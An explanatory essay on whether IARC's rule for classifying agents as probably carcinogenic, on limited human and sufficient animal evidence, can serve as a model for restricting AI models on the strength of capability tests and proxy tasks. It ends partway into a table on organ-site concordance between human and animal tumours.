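# Restricting AI models on capability tests: IARC's rule for limited human and sufficient animal evidence as a model

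## What does cancer classification have to do with restricting AI models?

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies chemicals and other agents by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer in people. The best evidence would come from people, but many cancers appear decades after exposure. Researchers cannot ethically give volunteers a suspected carcinogen, and studies of people exposed at work or at home often cannot rule out other explanations. IARC therefore also considers animal experiments, and under certain conditions it will call an agent "probably carcinogenic" when the animal evidence is convincing and the human evidence is only suggestive.

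AI developers and the governments that oversee them have a similar problem. They want to know, before anyone tries, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They can't test this directly, so they give the model safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Some developers then use the results to limit what the model will do or who may use it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argue that developers cannot wait for severe harms to occur before preparing for them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based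 AI Policy*, accept that policy needs evidence, but warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. These arguments leave open how much evidence is enough and of what kind, a question IARC answers for cancer in written rules.

### IARC and its Monographs

IARC describes itself as the cancer research arm of the World Health Organization. It dates from 1965, and governments and others soon began asking it for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. In 1971 its Governing Council resolved to prepare a series of monographs on chemicals. The series, now called the IARC Monographs, has long covered more than chemicals. An IARC "agent" can be a virus, a form of radiation, a drug or an occupation such as painting.

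For each volume, IARC convenes a Working Group of outside scientists, who meet for about eight days and grade three streams of evidence: cancer in humans, cancer in experimental animals, and mechanisms, meaning what the agent does inside the body that could lead to cancer. They then combine the grades to place the agent in one class. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) counts 135 agents in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 98 in Group 2A (probably carcinogenic) and 329 in Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic). Group 3 holds agents that IARC cannot classify, so being in it does not mean an agent is safe.

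IARC's classes rank the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer. In the Preamble that sets out the programme's rules, IARC (2019) states that "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, so a Group 2A label does not correspond to any particular probability. A Group 1 agent is also not necessarily more potent than a Group 2A agent. Readers often miss these points, and López-Lázaro (2025) argues in *Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* that the class names can confuse the public, health professionals and policymakers.

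IARC classifies cancer hazards but does not regulate them. The Monographs make no recommendations on legislation or other policy, because countries differ in their priorities and options. But according to the Preamble, identifying a cancer hazard should trigger some action to protect public health, either directly or after a separate assessment of the risk.

### Hazard and risk

The Preamble calls the distinction between hazard and risk "fundamental". A cancer hazard is an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk is the estimated chance that people exposed to a particular amount of it will develop the disease. In 2019 IARC changed the series title to match, replacing "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" with "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

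In 2025, for example, IARC placed automotive gasoline in Group 1, on sufficient evidence that it causes bladder cancer and acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, in adults. This classification identifies a hazard but doesn't measure the risk, which differs greatly between a driver who fills a tank once a week and a worker who breathes the vapour through every shift. IARC identifies hazards even where the risk looks low in some settings, partly because low exposure may be widespread and partly because nobody has measured exposure in many populations.

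An example from AI is OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which it outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This ability is a hazard because it could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The size of the risk depends on facts outside the model: how many people want to do this, whether the model's filters stop them, and whether they can get the materials. A DNA supplier that starts screening its orders lowers the risk without changing the model's ability.

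*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the AI literature often uses "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, although they have different meanings in the fields they come from. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes a "hazard taxonomy" that sorts the content of a model's answers, but its developers did not design it to assess the risk of actual harm. IARC's usage applies to AI fairly easily. A hazard is a model's capacity to cause harm under some conditions, and the risk is the probability and size of that harm given how people use the model.

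### Testing and restricting AI models

A capability test evaluates whether a model can do, or help a person do, something dangerous. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind runs these tests. Its researchers work out plausible ways an attacker could use a model to cause severe harm, then choose tasks that test the abilities the attacker would need and see whether the model can score highly on them. They set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability at which misuse becomes possible, and tie it to a measurable score. A low score supports the argument that the model needs no special protection, but a high score is harder to interpret, because the tasks only represent the attack and an attacker would still have to carry it out.

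The test often relies on a proxy task, a safe task that replaces the dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapon-making could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and that publishing its results might teach the wrong people. Researchers therefore measure how much a model helps with a similar but harmless task, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. Some direct evidence may exist, especially on how states use AI, but much of it is classified.

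A model can do well on a test and still add little to what a person could find with a search engine. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The objection is fair, since a trial may show that the model made no difference or made people perform worse.

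Researchers disagree about how far to trust these tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science as not fully mature and says that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether current evaluations understate or overstate the risk from biological and chemical weapons. The two views are compatible, because a test can underestimate the most a determined expert could get from a model and still exaggerate what an ordinary novice would achieve with it.

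A restriction is any limit on a model. The mildest are filters and training that make the model refuse certain requests, and the strictest is a ban. Between these, a developer can monitor users for signs of misuse, delay a release, or open the model only to people it has vetted, as Google DeepMind has done with AlphaProteo, a system that designs proteins.

IARC generally classifies an agent as probably carcinogenic to humans when experiments have established that it causes cancer in animals, and studies of people show a credible link to cancer that chance, bias or some other factor might still explain. Governments then decide what, if anything, to do about the agent.

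When a model does so well on capability tests that its developer cannot rule out serious help to, say, a novice attempting to build a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards or narrows access, even if no one has observed such harm. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Its tests had not shown definitively that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would.

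IARC does not place an agent in Group 2A on the basis of animal experiments alone. If the human studies are inadequate, it generally also requires strong evidence from human cells or tissues, and without that evidence it places the agent in Group 2B. The practice of restricting AI models on capability tests has no settled equivalent of this requirement. IARC also only classifies agents, while an AI developer goes directly from a test result to a restriction. An AI policy based on IARC's rule would have to specify both what mix of direct and substitute evidence is enough for a classification and what actions that classification permits.

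The amount of direct evidence varies from harm to harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates risks with clear and established evidence, such as scams and privacy violations, from those where the evidence is unclear but growing, such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues have since reported more evidence of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks, but for biological weapons they still describe mainly tests and proxies. A rule that required some direct evidence would therefore treat hacking and biological weapons differently, even if a model scored equally well on tests of both.

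### Earlier comparisons between AI and chemicals

Debates about AI regulation usually draw on comparisons other than cancer classification. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body, says that people in the United Kingdom commonly compare AI regulation with the regimes for medicines, financial services and climate policy. In the United States, the favoured comparison is with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires experiments before it licenses a drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why this kind of approval, if applied simplistically, would suit the most advanced AI models badly.

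Chemical regulation comes up less often as a model for AI. An early example is the blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), which is framed as a thought experiment. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a company that wants to make or import large amounts of a potentially hazardous substance must register it and supply safety data, on the principle "no data, no market". Companies share data and costs, partly to reduce animal testing. The post proposes similar duties to register, test under agreed protocols and share costs for well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition. It acknowledges that sharing AI data can raise privacy problems, that society may prefer to ban some uses outright, and that few applications may have similar enough data needs for sharing to be worthwhile. The proposal covers who must produce evidence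 but barely addresses how strong that evidence must be before anyone restricts a product.

A 2026 Substack essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, goes much further, comparing AI to PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed this early warning, and PFAS spread into raincoats, food packaging and drinking water before public research caught up. IARC convened a Working Group on two of the chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, in November 2023, about six decades after the rat findings. The essay's author expects the same trouble with AI, because the companies that profit from the models also hold much of the evidence about them. *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with Rob Bilott,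 a lawyer who has fought chemical companies over PFAS for nearly three decades, draws a similar lesson about slow and invisible harms.

Most of the essay is about how the United States learned to regulate such substances. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbade any food additive shown to cause cancer in humans or animals, at any dose. When the FDA used it against artificial sweeteners based on rat studies, critics objected that the rats had received unrealistic amounts. By the early 1980s federal agencies were deriving very different estimates of risk from the same studies, because each extrapolated using its own assumptions. The National Research Council responded in 1983 with a report known in the field as the Red Book. It separated risk assessment (what the harm is, and how confident anyone can be) from risk management (what to do about it), and divided assessment into four steps: hazard identification,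 dose-response, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. IARC's Monographs deal mainly with the first step.

The essay recommends the same separation for AI. At present, when a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much the choice of test determined that conclusion. Better measurement would not end such arguments. The essay cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's complaint that ever finer quantification can become a permanent excuse for delay. It also gives a recent example of political influence on the method itself. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. According to the essay, the order cited no supporting evidence.

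The essay acknowledges several limits. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation does not change, whereas AI models multiply and a minor adjustment can alter how safe one is. Restrictions on systems that produce text and images also affect free expression, unlike limits on industrial chemicals. For classification, the instability of AI models is the more serious problem, because a finding about gasoline stays useful for decades, while a finding about an AI model may be out of date after its next round of training. The essay is also chiefly about damage that builds up gradually from systems already in use, such as hiring software that keeps ranking certain candidates lower, which is a different problem from a model that might one day help with a weapon.

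No published work appears to apply IARC's classes to AI models. The closest scheme is *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It rates the quality of an agent's features separately from the evidence for them. A strong mechanism that appears only in the documentation gets a rating of 3 at evidence level E1, and the same mechanism found in the code gets E2. IARC likewise separates the strength of evidence from the size of the effect. But *AgentStripes* grades how well an agent is built and documented, not its capacity for harm, so a detailed comparison between Group 2A and capability tests has to start from the two practices themselves.

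## How does IARC combine limited human evidence with animal evidence?

An IARC Working Group grades each of the three streams of evidence in fixed terms such as "sufficient" and "limited", then looks up the combination in a table to find the agent's group. IARC set out the current grades and table in its 2019 Preamble.

At the meeting, separate subgroups of specialists review the evidence on human cancer, animal cancer, mechanisms, and human exposure to the agent. Each subgroup revises the drafts and writes a summary. The whole Working Group then reviews the drafts and summaries in plenary session and tries to reach consensus on each grade. Exposure gets no grade of its own, but it affects the other grades because a study that measured exposure badly can provide little evidence about whether the agent causes cancer.

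### Grading the human studies

Nearly all the human evidence is observational. In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people, often workers in one industry, and see who develops cancer. In a case–control study, they compare the past exposures of people with and without cancer. If cancer is more common among exposed people, the study has found a positive association. The agent may be the cause, but the association could also be due to chance, bias (a flaw in how researchers selected people or gathered information) or confounding (something else that tends to accompany the exposure and causes the cancer).

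IARC defines four grades by how well the studies deal with these explanations:

- Sufficient evidence: the studies show a positive association, and the Working Group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It regards the causal link as established.
- Limited evidence: a causal reading of the association is credible, but the Working Group cannot rule out those other explanations with reasonable confidence.
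- Inadequate evidence: the studies are too poor, too inconsistent or too imprecise to support a conclusion either way, or there are no studies.
- Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity: several high-quality studies, covering the full range of exposures that people encounter, agree in finding no association.

IARC grades the human evidence "inadequate" both when nobody has studied an agent in people and when several good studies contradict each other.

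The Working Group grades the evidence for each type of cancer separately and uses the highest grade in the classification. The 29 scientists who met in June 2024 found sufficient evidence that acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and synthetic fibres, causes lung cancer, and limited evidence that it causes bladder cancer. The lung cancer finding was enough to place acrylonitrile in Group 1.

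IARC evaluated talc, a mineral used in body powders, at the same meeting. According to IARC (2024), numerous studies consistently found more ovarian cancer among women who reported using powder in the genital area. But women with cancer may have reported their past use differently from other women, and some talc contains asbestos, which is known to cause ovarian cancer. Studies of women in the pulp and paper industry also found higher rates, but they involved few cases and the workers may also have been exposed to asbestos. The Working Group graded the human evidence as limited, a grade that can apply even when many studies agree.

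### Grading the animal experiments

In a typical animal experiment, researchers give groups of mice or rats different doses of an agent over much of their lives and compare their tumour counts with those of an untreated control group. Because researchers can assign the animals to groups at random and control their diet and surroundings, they can rule out many explanations that remain open in human studies. Working Groups check whether the researchers did this properly and used enough animals and suitable doses, and whether the animals lived long enough for tumours to appear. A tumour rate that rises with the dose strengthens the case that the agent causes the tumours.

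IARC calls animal evidence sufficient when it establishes a causal link to cancer. This normally requires an increase in malignant tumours, or in an appropriate combination of benign and malignant tumours, in at least two species or in at least two independent studies of one species. Studies count as independent if researchers ran them at different times, in different laboratories or under different protocols. A single well-conducted study can be enough if it finds the increase in both sexes of one species, ideally under Good Laboratory Practice, a formal quality standard. In exceptional cases, one study in one sex is enough if the tumours are very unusual in number, location, type or age of onset, or if they appear at many sites.

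Animal evidence is limited when it suggests that the agent causes cancer but has a serious gap, such as resting on a single experiment that does not meet the conditions above or showing only benign tumours. The evidence is inadequate when major flaws make the studies uninterpretable or when no studies exist. A Working Group can also conclude that the evidence suggests the agent does not cause cancer in animals, but only if well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species are negative.

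"Sufficient" animal evidence can come from a long series of experiments or from one very good one. For talc, it came from a single study of rats that inhaled it. The females developed malignant tumours of the lung and of the adrenal medulla, the inner part of the adrenal gland, and the males developed a mixture of benign and malignant adrenal tumours. The Working Group accepted this as sufficient because the study was of high quality and found tumours in both sexes, including a rare type.

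Limited human evidence can help support a Group 2A classification, but limited animal evidence contributes nothing to the final class. The outside experts IARC convened to revise the Preamble therefore considered reducing the animal grades to "sufficient" and "less than sufficient". Their *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) instead recommended keeping all the grades because they give readers a fuller picture of the evidence.

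### Grading the evidence on mechanisms

Mechanistic studies do not have to wait for tumours to appear. To organise them, IARC uses a list of ten "key characteristics of carcinogens" that Smith and colleagues published in 2016. It comes from a review of agents already known to cause cancer in people. In plain terms, a carcinogen may do one or more of the following:

1. react readily with DNA and proteins because it is electrophilic (it attracts electrons), or turn into something electrophilic in the body;
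2. damage genetic material, which makes it "genotoxic";
3. interfere with DNA repair or make the genome unstable;
4. cause epigenetic changes, which affect the activity of genes without changing their sequence;
5. cause oxidative stress, an excess of reactive oxygen compounds in cells;
6. cause long-lasting inflammation;
7. suppress the immune system;
8. act through receptors, such as those that respond to hormones;
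9. make cells "immortal", so that they keep dividing without limit;
10. alter how cells multiply, die or obtain nutrients.

An agent does not need all ten key characteristics to be a carcinogen. Ethylene oxide, for example, is mainly genotoxic, and the cancer drug etoposide alters DNA repair. Having one of the characteristics also does not make an agent a carcinogen. IARC advises caution about oxidative stress on its own, since substances that do not cause cancer can also produce it. IARC's *Key Characteristics-associated End-points for Evaluating Mechanistic Evidence of Carcinogenic Hazards* (2025) reports that Working Groups have used the list for about a hundred agents in 23 volumes.

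Mechanistic evidence is strong when results from several different experimental systems agree and the evidence as a whole is coherent. "Strong" refers to the evidence, not to the agent's potency. Strong evidence usually includes many studies in at least one species of mammal. Tests on bacteria or non-human cells can support a finding of strong evidence but typically cannot establish it alone. Evidence is limited if it covers a narrow range of experiments or contains unexplained inconsistencies. It is inadequate if there are few data, doubts about the studies are unresolved, or the results are negative.

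A Working Group that finds strong evidence of key characteristics must also specify the source of that evidence, which often determines the classification. The evidence may come from people exposed to the agent, from human primary cells or tissues (taken from people and studied in the laboratory), or from experimental systems such as live rodents.

For talc, the strong evidence came from human primary cells, which showed changes associated with cell growth, and from various experimental systems, which showed chronic inflammation. The Working Group concentrated on experiments in which asbestos contamination was highly unlikely. These experiments therefore addressed the contamination problem that the human studies could not resolve, although they measured inflammation and cell growth rather than ovarian cancer.

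### Combining the grades

For Group 2A, IARC generally requires at least two of three findings: limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, and strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens. At least one of these findings must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues. Group 2B generally requires only one of the three, whether or not it involves people or human cells or tissues.

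| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanisms | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any system | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
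| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with members in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any system | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2B |
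| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3 |
| All other combinations | | | 3 |

IARC places an agent in Group 2B if it has either limited human evidence or sufficient animal evidence, and in Group 2A if it has both. The combination is stronger because the two kinds of study have different weaknesses. The human studies observe people directly but leave other explanations open. Animal experiments can exclude most of those explanations, but someone still has to judge whether the results apply to people.

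This reasoning has a gap because the rule does not require animals and humans to develop the same type of tumour. For talc, there was limited evidence of ovarian cancer in women and sufficient evidence of adrenal and lung tumours in rats. The rat tumours make it more plausible that talc can cause some kind of cancer, but they provide much less support for the claim that it causes ovarian cancer.

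Strong mechanistic evidence can take the place of animal tumours. In December 2026 IARC announced that a group of 20 experts had put cannabis smoking in Group 2A. Reuters' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026) reports that the decision was based on limited evidence of testicular cancer in people and strong evidence that the smoke triggers biological changes associated with cancer. The stated grounds did not include animal tumours.

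Mechanistic evidence can also take the place of human cancer studies, but only if it comes from human cells or tissues. For example, three pesticides that IARC evaluated in late 2025 all had sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in experimental systems, according to *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (2025). Atrazine and alachlor also had limited evidence of cancer in humans, and the Working Group put them in Group 2A. It classified vinclozolin on the animal and mechanistic evidence alone and put it in Group 2B.

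A Working Group reached a similar result in June 2026 for three phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible. IARC (2026) reports that butyl benzyl phthalate (BBzP) and diisononyl phthalate (DINP) had sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence, but inadequate evidence in humans. The group put both in Group 2B. Under the table, this implies that the strong mechanistic evidence did not come from human cells or tissues, which would have put them in Group 2A. Dibutyl phthalate (DBP) had only limited animal evidence, but it also went in Group 2B because of its mechanistic evidence. Almost everyone has some contact with these chemicals, but that did not affect the classification, which concerns hazard and not risk.

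Talc met all three combinations of human, animal and mechanistic evidence that qualify an agent for Group 2A: limited human evidence with sufficient animal evidence, limited human evidence with strong mechanistic evidence, and sufficient animal evidence with strong mechanistic evidence in human cells. Meeting all three does not raise the classification. To reach Group 1, talc would need either sufficient evidence of cancer in humans or strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people alongside the animal evidence.

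IARC can also classify an agent in Group 2A without any of the three usual findings if there is strong evidence that its mechanism places it in the same class as a known or probable carcinogen.

### What changed in 2019

Before 2019, Working Groups usually reached a preliminary classification from the human and animal evidence and then used mechanistic evidence to move the agent up or down. An older list of classifications from IARC (2019) shows some of these adjustments. Phenacetin, a painkiller, moved up to Group 1 with support from "other relevant data", and amitrole, a weedkiller, moved down to Group 3.

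In November 2018, the Advisory Group that revised the rules recommended that Working Groups treat evidence on mechanisms as a full third stream, alongside human and animal evidence, and consider all three together. IARC explains the change in the group's report. Laboratories were running fewer conventional animal studies and producing more research on mechanisms. Human studies were available only for agents to which people had been exposed long enough ago for cancers to appear, so there might be no useful human studies of newer agents.

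The group also clarified the difference between Groups 2A and 2B, which some people had found unclear. Group 2A requires at least two streams of evidence, while Group 2B requires only one. The group considered merging the two categories but decided that they represented distinctly different strengths of evidence. A merger would also have made past evaluations confusing and forced national authorities to revise procedures that rely on IARC's groups. The group also considered replacing "probably" and "possibly", but terms that other agencies use, such as "presumed human carcinogen", would have caused other misunderstandings because those agencies apply different criteria.

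IARC dropped Group 4, the class for agents "probably not carcinogenic to humans", after the Advisory Group recommended merging it into Group 3. The public had misunderstood the label, and IARC reviews only agents that there is already some reason to suspect. It is also almost impossible to show that an agent causes no cancer in any population at any level of exposure. A Working Group may still add a sentence describing a Group 3 agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity.

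The new rules apply from Volume 124 of the Monographs onwards. Older evaluations, including some Group 2A classifications that rest on limited human evidence alone, remain in force until IARC re-evaluates the agent. Under the current table, an agent with only that evidence would normally belong in Group 2B. Readers therefore have to check when and on what grounds IARC placed an agent in Group 2A.

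The overall numbers include classifications from both periods. In the July 2026 version of its online database, IARC lists 498 agents in Group 3, nearly half of the total. Group 2A is the smallest class, with 99 agents, including cannabis smoking.

### Styrene, styrene-7,8-oxide and quinoline

In March 2018, shortly before the revision, 23 scientists met to evaluate three industrial chemicals for Volume 121 of the IARC Monographs. Manufacturers make polystyrene from styrene. The human body converts styrene mainly into styrene-7,8-oxide, which manufacturers also use to make epoxy resins. Quinoline occurs in tobacco smoke and polluted air, and is used to make drugs and dyes. *Carcinogenicity of quinoline, styrene, and styrene-7,8-oxide* (IARC Monographs Vol 121 Group, 2018) explains the group's reasoning.

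For styrene, the most informative human studies covered more than 100,000 workers in the reinforced plastics industry. In a Danish cohort, acute myeloid leukaemia became much more common as workers' total exposure rose, when the researchers allowed 15 years for the disease to develop. An American study found more deaths from myeloid leukaemia among the most heavily exposed workers. A European cohort showed no overall increase, though deaths rose with the average intensity of exposure in one analysis. The Working Group found it credible that styrene causes cancers of the blood and lymphatic system, but it could not rule out chance, bias or confounding, so it graded the human evidence as limited. In animals, styrene caused lung tumours in several strains of mice and, in one of two inhalation studies, malignant mammary tumours in female rats. The group graded the animal evidence as sufficient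 and placed styrene in Group 2A on the combination of the two.

The group also found strong mechanistic evidence, some of it in exposed people. Studies had reported higher levels of the hormone prolactin in these people, which the group took as strong evidence that styrene acts through receptors. Under the current table, strong evidence of a key characteristic in exposed people, together with sufficient animal evidence, can lead to Group 1. Styrene would not automatically be placed there, because the Preamble says only that Group 1 "may" apply in such a case and the 2018 group was working with different terms. But a new evaluation would have to address whether this evidence justifies Group 1.

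The evidence that styrene-7,8-oxide causes cancer in humans was inadequate. In mice and rats, it caused tumours of the forestomach, a part of the stomach people do not have. It also caused liver tumours in male mice and mammary tumours in male rats. It binds directly to DNA, and it damaged genes and chromosomes in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers had found the products of this binding in the blood and urine of exposed workers. The Working Group concluded that this mechanism operates in humans and put the chemical in Group 2A.

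The animal evidence on quinoline was at least as striking. It caused rare tumours in both mice and rats. Malignant tumours were common even at the lowest dose, appeared quickly and killed animals early. Quinoline was also clearly genotoxic in experimental systems. But there were no human data on either cancer or mechanisms, so the Working Group put quinoline in Group 2B.

Quinoline and styrene-7,8-oxide would probably stay in their different groups under the current table. They are classified differently because of the mechanistic evidence from people and human cells, not the strength of the animal results. Quinoline's lower classification does not show that it is less dangerous, because nobody had done the human research that might have put it in a higher group.

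### When animal tumours do not count

Some chemicals cause tumours in rodents through processes that do not occur in people. An IARC Working Group may disregard such tumours only if there is strong evidence that the mechanism does not operate in humans. The group considers each tumour site separately. The animal evidence still counts towards the classification if the remaining tumours amount to sufficient evidence. Otherwise, an agent with limited human evidence goes in Group 2B instead of 2A, and an agent with inadequate human evidence goes in Group 3, unless another finding supports a higher class.

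Animal tumours count unless there is strong evidence that they are not relevant to people. Anyone who wants to exclude them must provide that evidence, and doubts about their relevance are not enough. This exception typically does not apply when there is strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens.

The 2018 group considered an argument of this kind for styrene. Under a proposed mechanism specific to rodents, an enzyme called CYP2F2 converts styrene into a compound that kills certain cells in the lungs of mice. The surrounding tissue then multiplies to repair the damage, which eventually leads to tumours. Researchers tested this with mice that lacked the enzyme and mice that carried a human version instead. Styrene did not damage the lungs of either, which suggests that CYP2F2 is necessary for the damage.

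The experiment's weakness was its choice of mice. The researchers had modified C57Bl/6 mice, a strain in which styrene did not cause lung tumours even when the enzyme was present. The tumours appeared in a different strain, CD-1. The experiment could therefore show that the enzyme was needed for the early damage, but not that it was needed for the cancer. The extra cell growth also soon faded, even when exposure continued. The IARC Monographs Vol 121 Group concluded that the steps leading to the mouse tumours had not been established, but still counted the tumours as evidence.

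Accepting the argument might not have changed styrene's classification under the current rules. Styrene had limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence, which together are enough for Group 2A even if the animal evidence is less than sufficient. For an agent without strong mechanistic evidence, the outcome of the same dispute could determine whether it is placed in Group 2A or Group 2B. The rule does not establish how often animal tumours are misleading in practice.

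### Judgement and exceptions

IARC does not treat the table as binding in every case. The Preamble says that the framework may not cover every relevant factor. A Working Group may "exceptionally" place an agent in a different group from the one the table indicates, as long as it gives a clear rationale. The definitions of Groups 2A and 2B also say that these categories "generally" apply when their conditions are met.

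Working Groups exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they grade the evidence. They have no numerical test for whether they can rule out bias with "reasonable confidence". The experts who revised the Preamble argued in IARC's report that observational studies differ too much for standard checklists and formulas to work well, and asked Working Groups to explain their reasoning instead. If members disagree substantially about the science, the group's consensus determines the classification. The published volume may describe the alternative views and how much support each had.

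Outsiders usually have to wait to examine this reasoning in full, because IARC publishes a short summary in *The Lancet Oncology* soon after a meeting and the complete volume much later. Reuters reports that the full review of cannabis smoking will take another 12 to 16 months.

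## How well do animal tests predict cancer in people?

A Group 2A classification is usually based partly on tumours in rodents, so its value depends on how well those tumours predict cancer in people. Scientists have good evidence about the sensitivity of animal tests, which is the share of human carcinogens they detect, but very little about their false-positive rate, which is the share of other agents they wrongly flag.

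### The two-year rodent study

The standard test, the long-term rodent bioassay, uses rats and mice, which are cheap to keep and live only two or three years. For each species, researchers randomly assign about 50 males and 50 females to a control group and to each of, usually, three dose groups, so a full study of both species needs about 800 animals. The treated animals receive the chemical in their food, water or air, or through a stomach tube, for about two years, which is most of their lives.

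A shorter experiment, typically 90 days long, helps researchers choose the doses. The highest is close to the "maximum tolerated dose", which causes mild signs of poisoning, such as slower weight gain, but should not shorten the animals' lives except through tumours. The other doses are fractions of the highest, and even the lowest may be far above anything people encounter.

Pathologists examine about 40 tissues from each animal under a microscope, whether it died early or survived to the end. For each type of tumour, they count the animals that have it and compare each dose group with the controls. They may add benign tumours to malignant ones if both arise from the same kind of cell and the benign ones look like a stage on the way to cancer. The statistics also have to allow for early deaths, because if a high dose kills many animals before tumours can appear, a simple count makes the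 chemical look safer than it is.

Researchers compare so many tissues and groups that some differences will arise by chance. When a tumour is too rare to judge from a single control group, data on untreated animals from past experiments, called historical controls, can help. But IARC warns in its Preamble against using historical controls to dismiss a significant increase over the study's own control group.

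### How many human carcinogens cause tumours in animals?

IARC justifies its use of animal evidence by noting that most known human carcinogens that have been adequately tested in animals have caused cancer in at least one species. In some cases, the animal results came before the human ones. IARC acknowledges that this cannot establish that everything that causes cancer in animals also causes it in people, but it considers the inference biologically plausible.

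Krewski, Rice and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance between sites of tumor development in humans and in experimental animals*, checked the observation against 111 agents in Group 1. They set aside 20 that had no adequate animal tests, including seven occupational exposures, such as painting, that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory and seven viruses for which animals are poor models. The remaining 91 agents all had some evidence of causing cancer in animals, which was sufficient for 82 and limited for nine.

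Only "sufficient" animal evidence counts towards a classification, so the relevant sensitivity is 82 out of 91, or 90%. This figure is slightly circular, because IARC placed eight of the 82 in Group 1 partly on the basis of the animal results, without sufficient human evidence. Excluding those eight gives 74 out of 83, or 89%.

A second bias is harder to correct. In a review of its own record, IARC notes that signs of cancer in animals often come before any evidence in people and help get an agent nominated for evaluation. Agents that look harmless in rodents probably attract less research. If some of them cause cancer in people, the effect may have gone unnoticed, which would leave them out of Group 1 and the count.

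These results are almost no help in estimating the false-positive rate, because every agent in the sample causes cancer in people. A test that came out positive for every chemical would have scored 100%. To measure the false-positive rate, researchers would need animal results for a large set of agents known not to cause cancer in people. Hardly any agents are known to be safe in this way, because it is so difficult to show that something never causes cancer. By the mid-1980s, IARC had evaluated 139 chemicals with inadequate human evidence, and 90 of them had sufficient evidence in animals. Some of the 90 may have been human carcinogens that nobody had studied well enough, and others may have been false positives.

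Comparing rats with mice gives some indication of how well cancer results in one species predict results in another. US government programmes tested 297 chemicals in both. Of these, 53 caused tumours in both species and 174 in neither, so the two species agreed on 76% of the chemicals. Another 48 caused tumours only in mice and 22 only in rats. Using the rat results to predict the mouse results would have identified 53 of the 101 mouse carcinogens (52%) and wrongly flagged 22 of the other 196 chemicals (11%).

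Rats and mice are similar animals tested under nearly identical conditions, so this level of agreement is not reassuring about how well the tests predict cancer in people. Some of the disagreement may arise because experiments with groups of 50 animals can easily miss a weak effect. Counting a positive result in either species misses fewer carcinogens but gives harmless chemicals more chances to test positive.

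### Do the tumours appear in the same organs?

Krewski and colleagues identified at least one tumour site in people and one in animals for 60 of the 111 agents. They grouped the sites into 14 organ and tissue systems and found that 52 of the 60 agents (87%) caused tumours in at least one of the same systems in people and animals. IARC published the same analysis in its Scientific Publication No. 165.

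The 87% figure is generous because radiation and tobacco smoke cause cancer in many organs, which gives them many chances to produce a match. A stricter measure takes one organ system at a time and calculates what share of the agents that cause tumours there in either people or animals do so in both. For the respiratory system, 21 agents caused tumours in people and 22 in animals. Sixteen of these did so in both, so the overlap was 16 out of 27 different agents, or 59%.

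| Organ or tissue system | Agents, people | Agents, animals | Agents, both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
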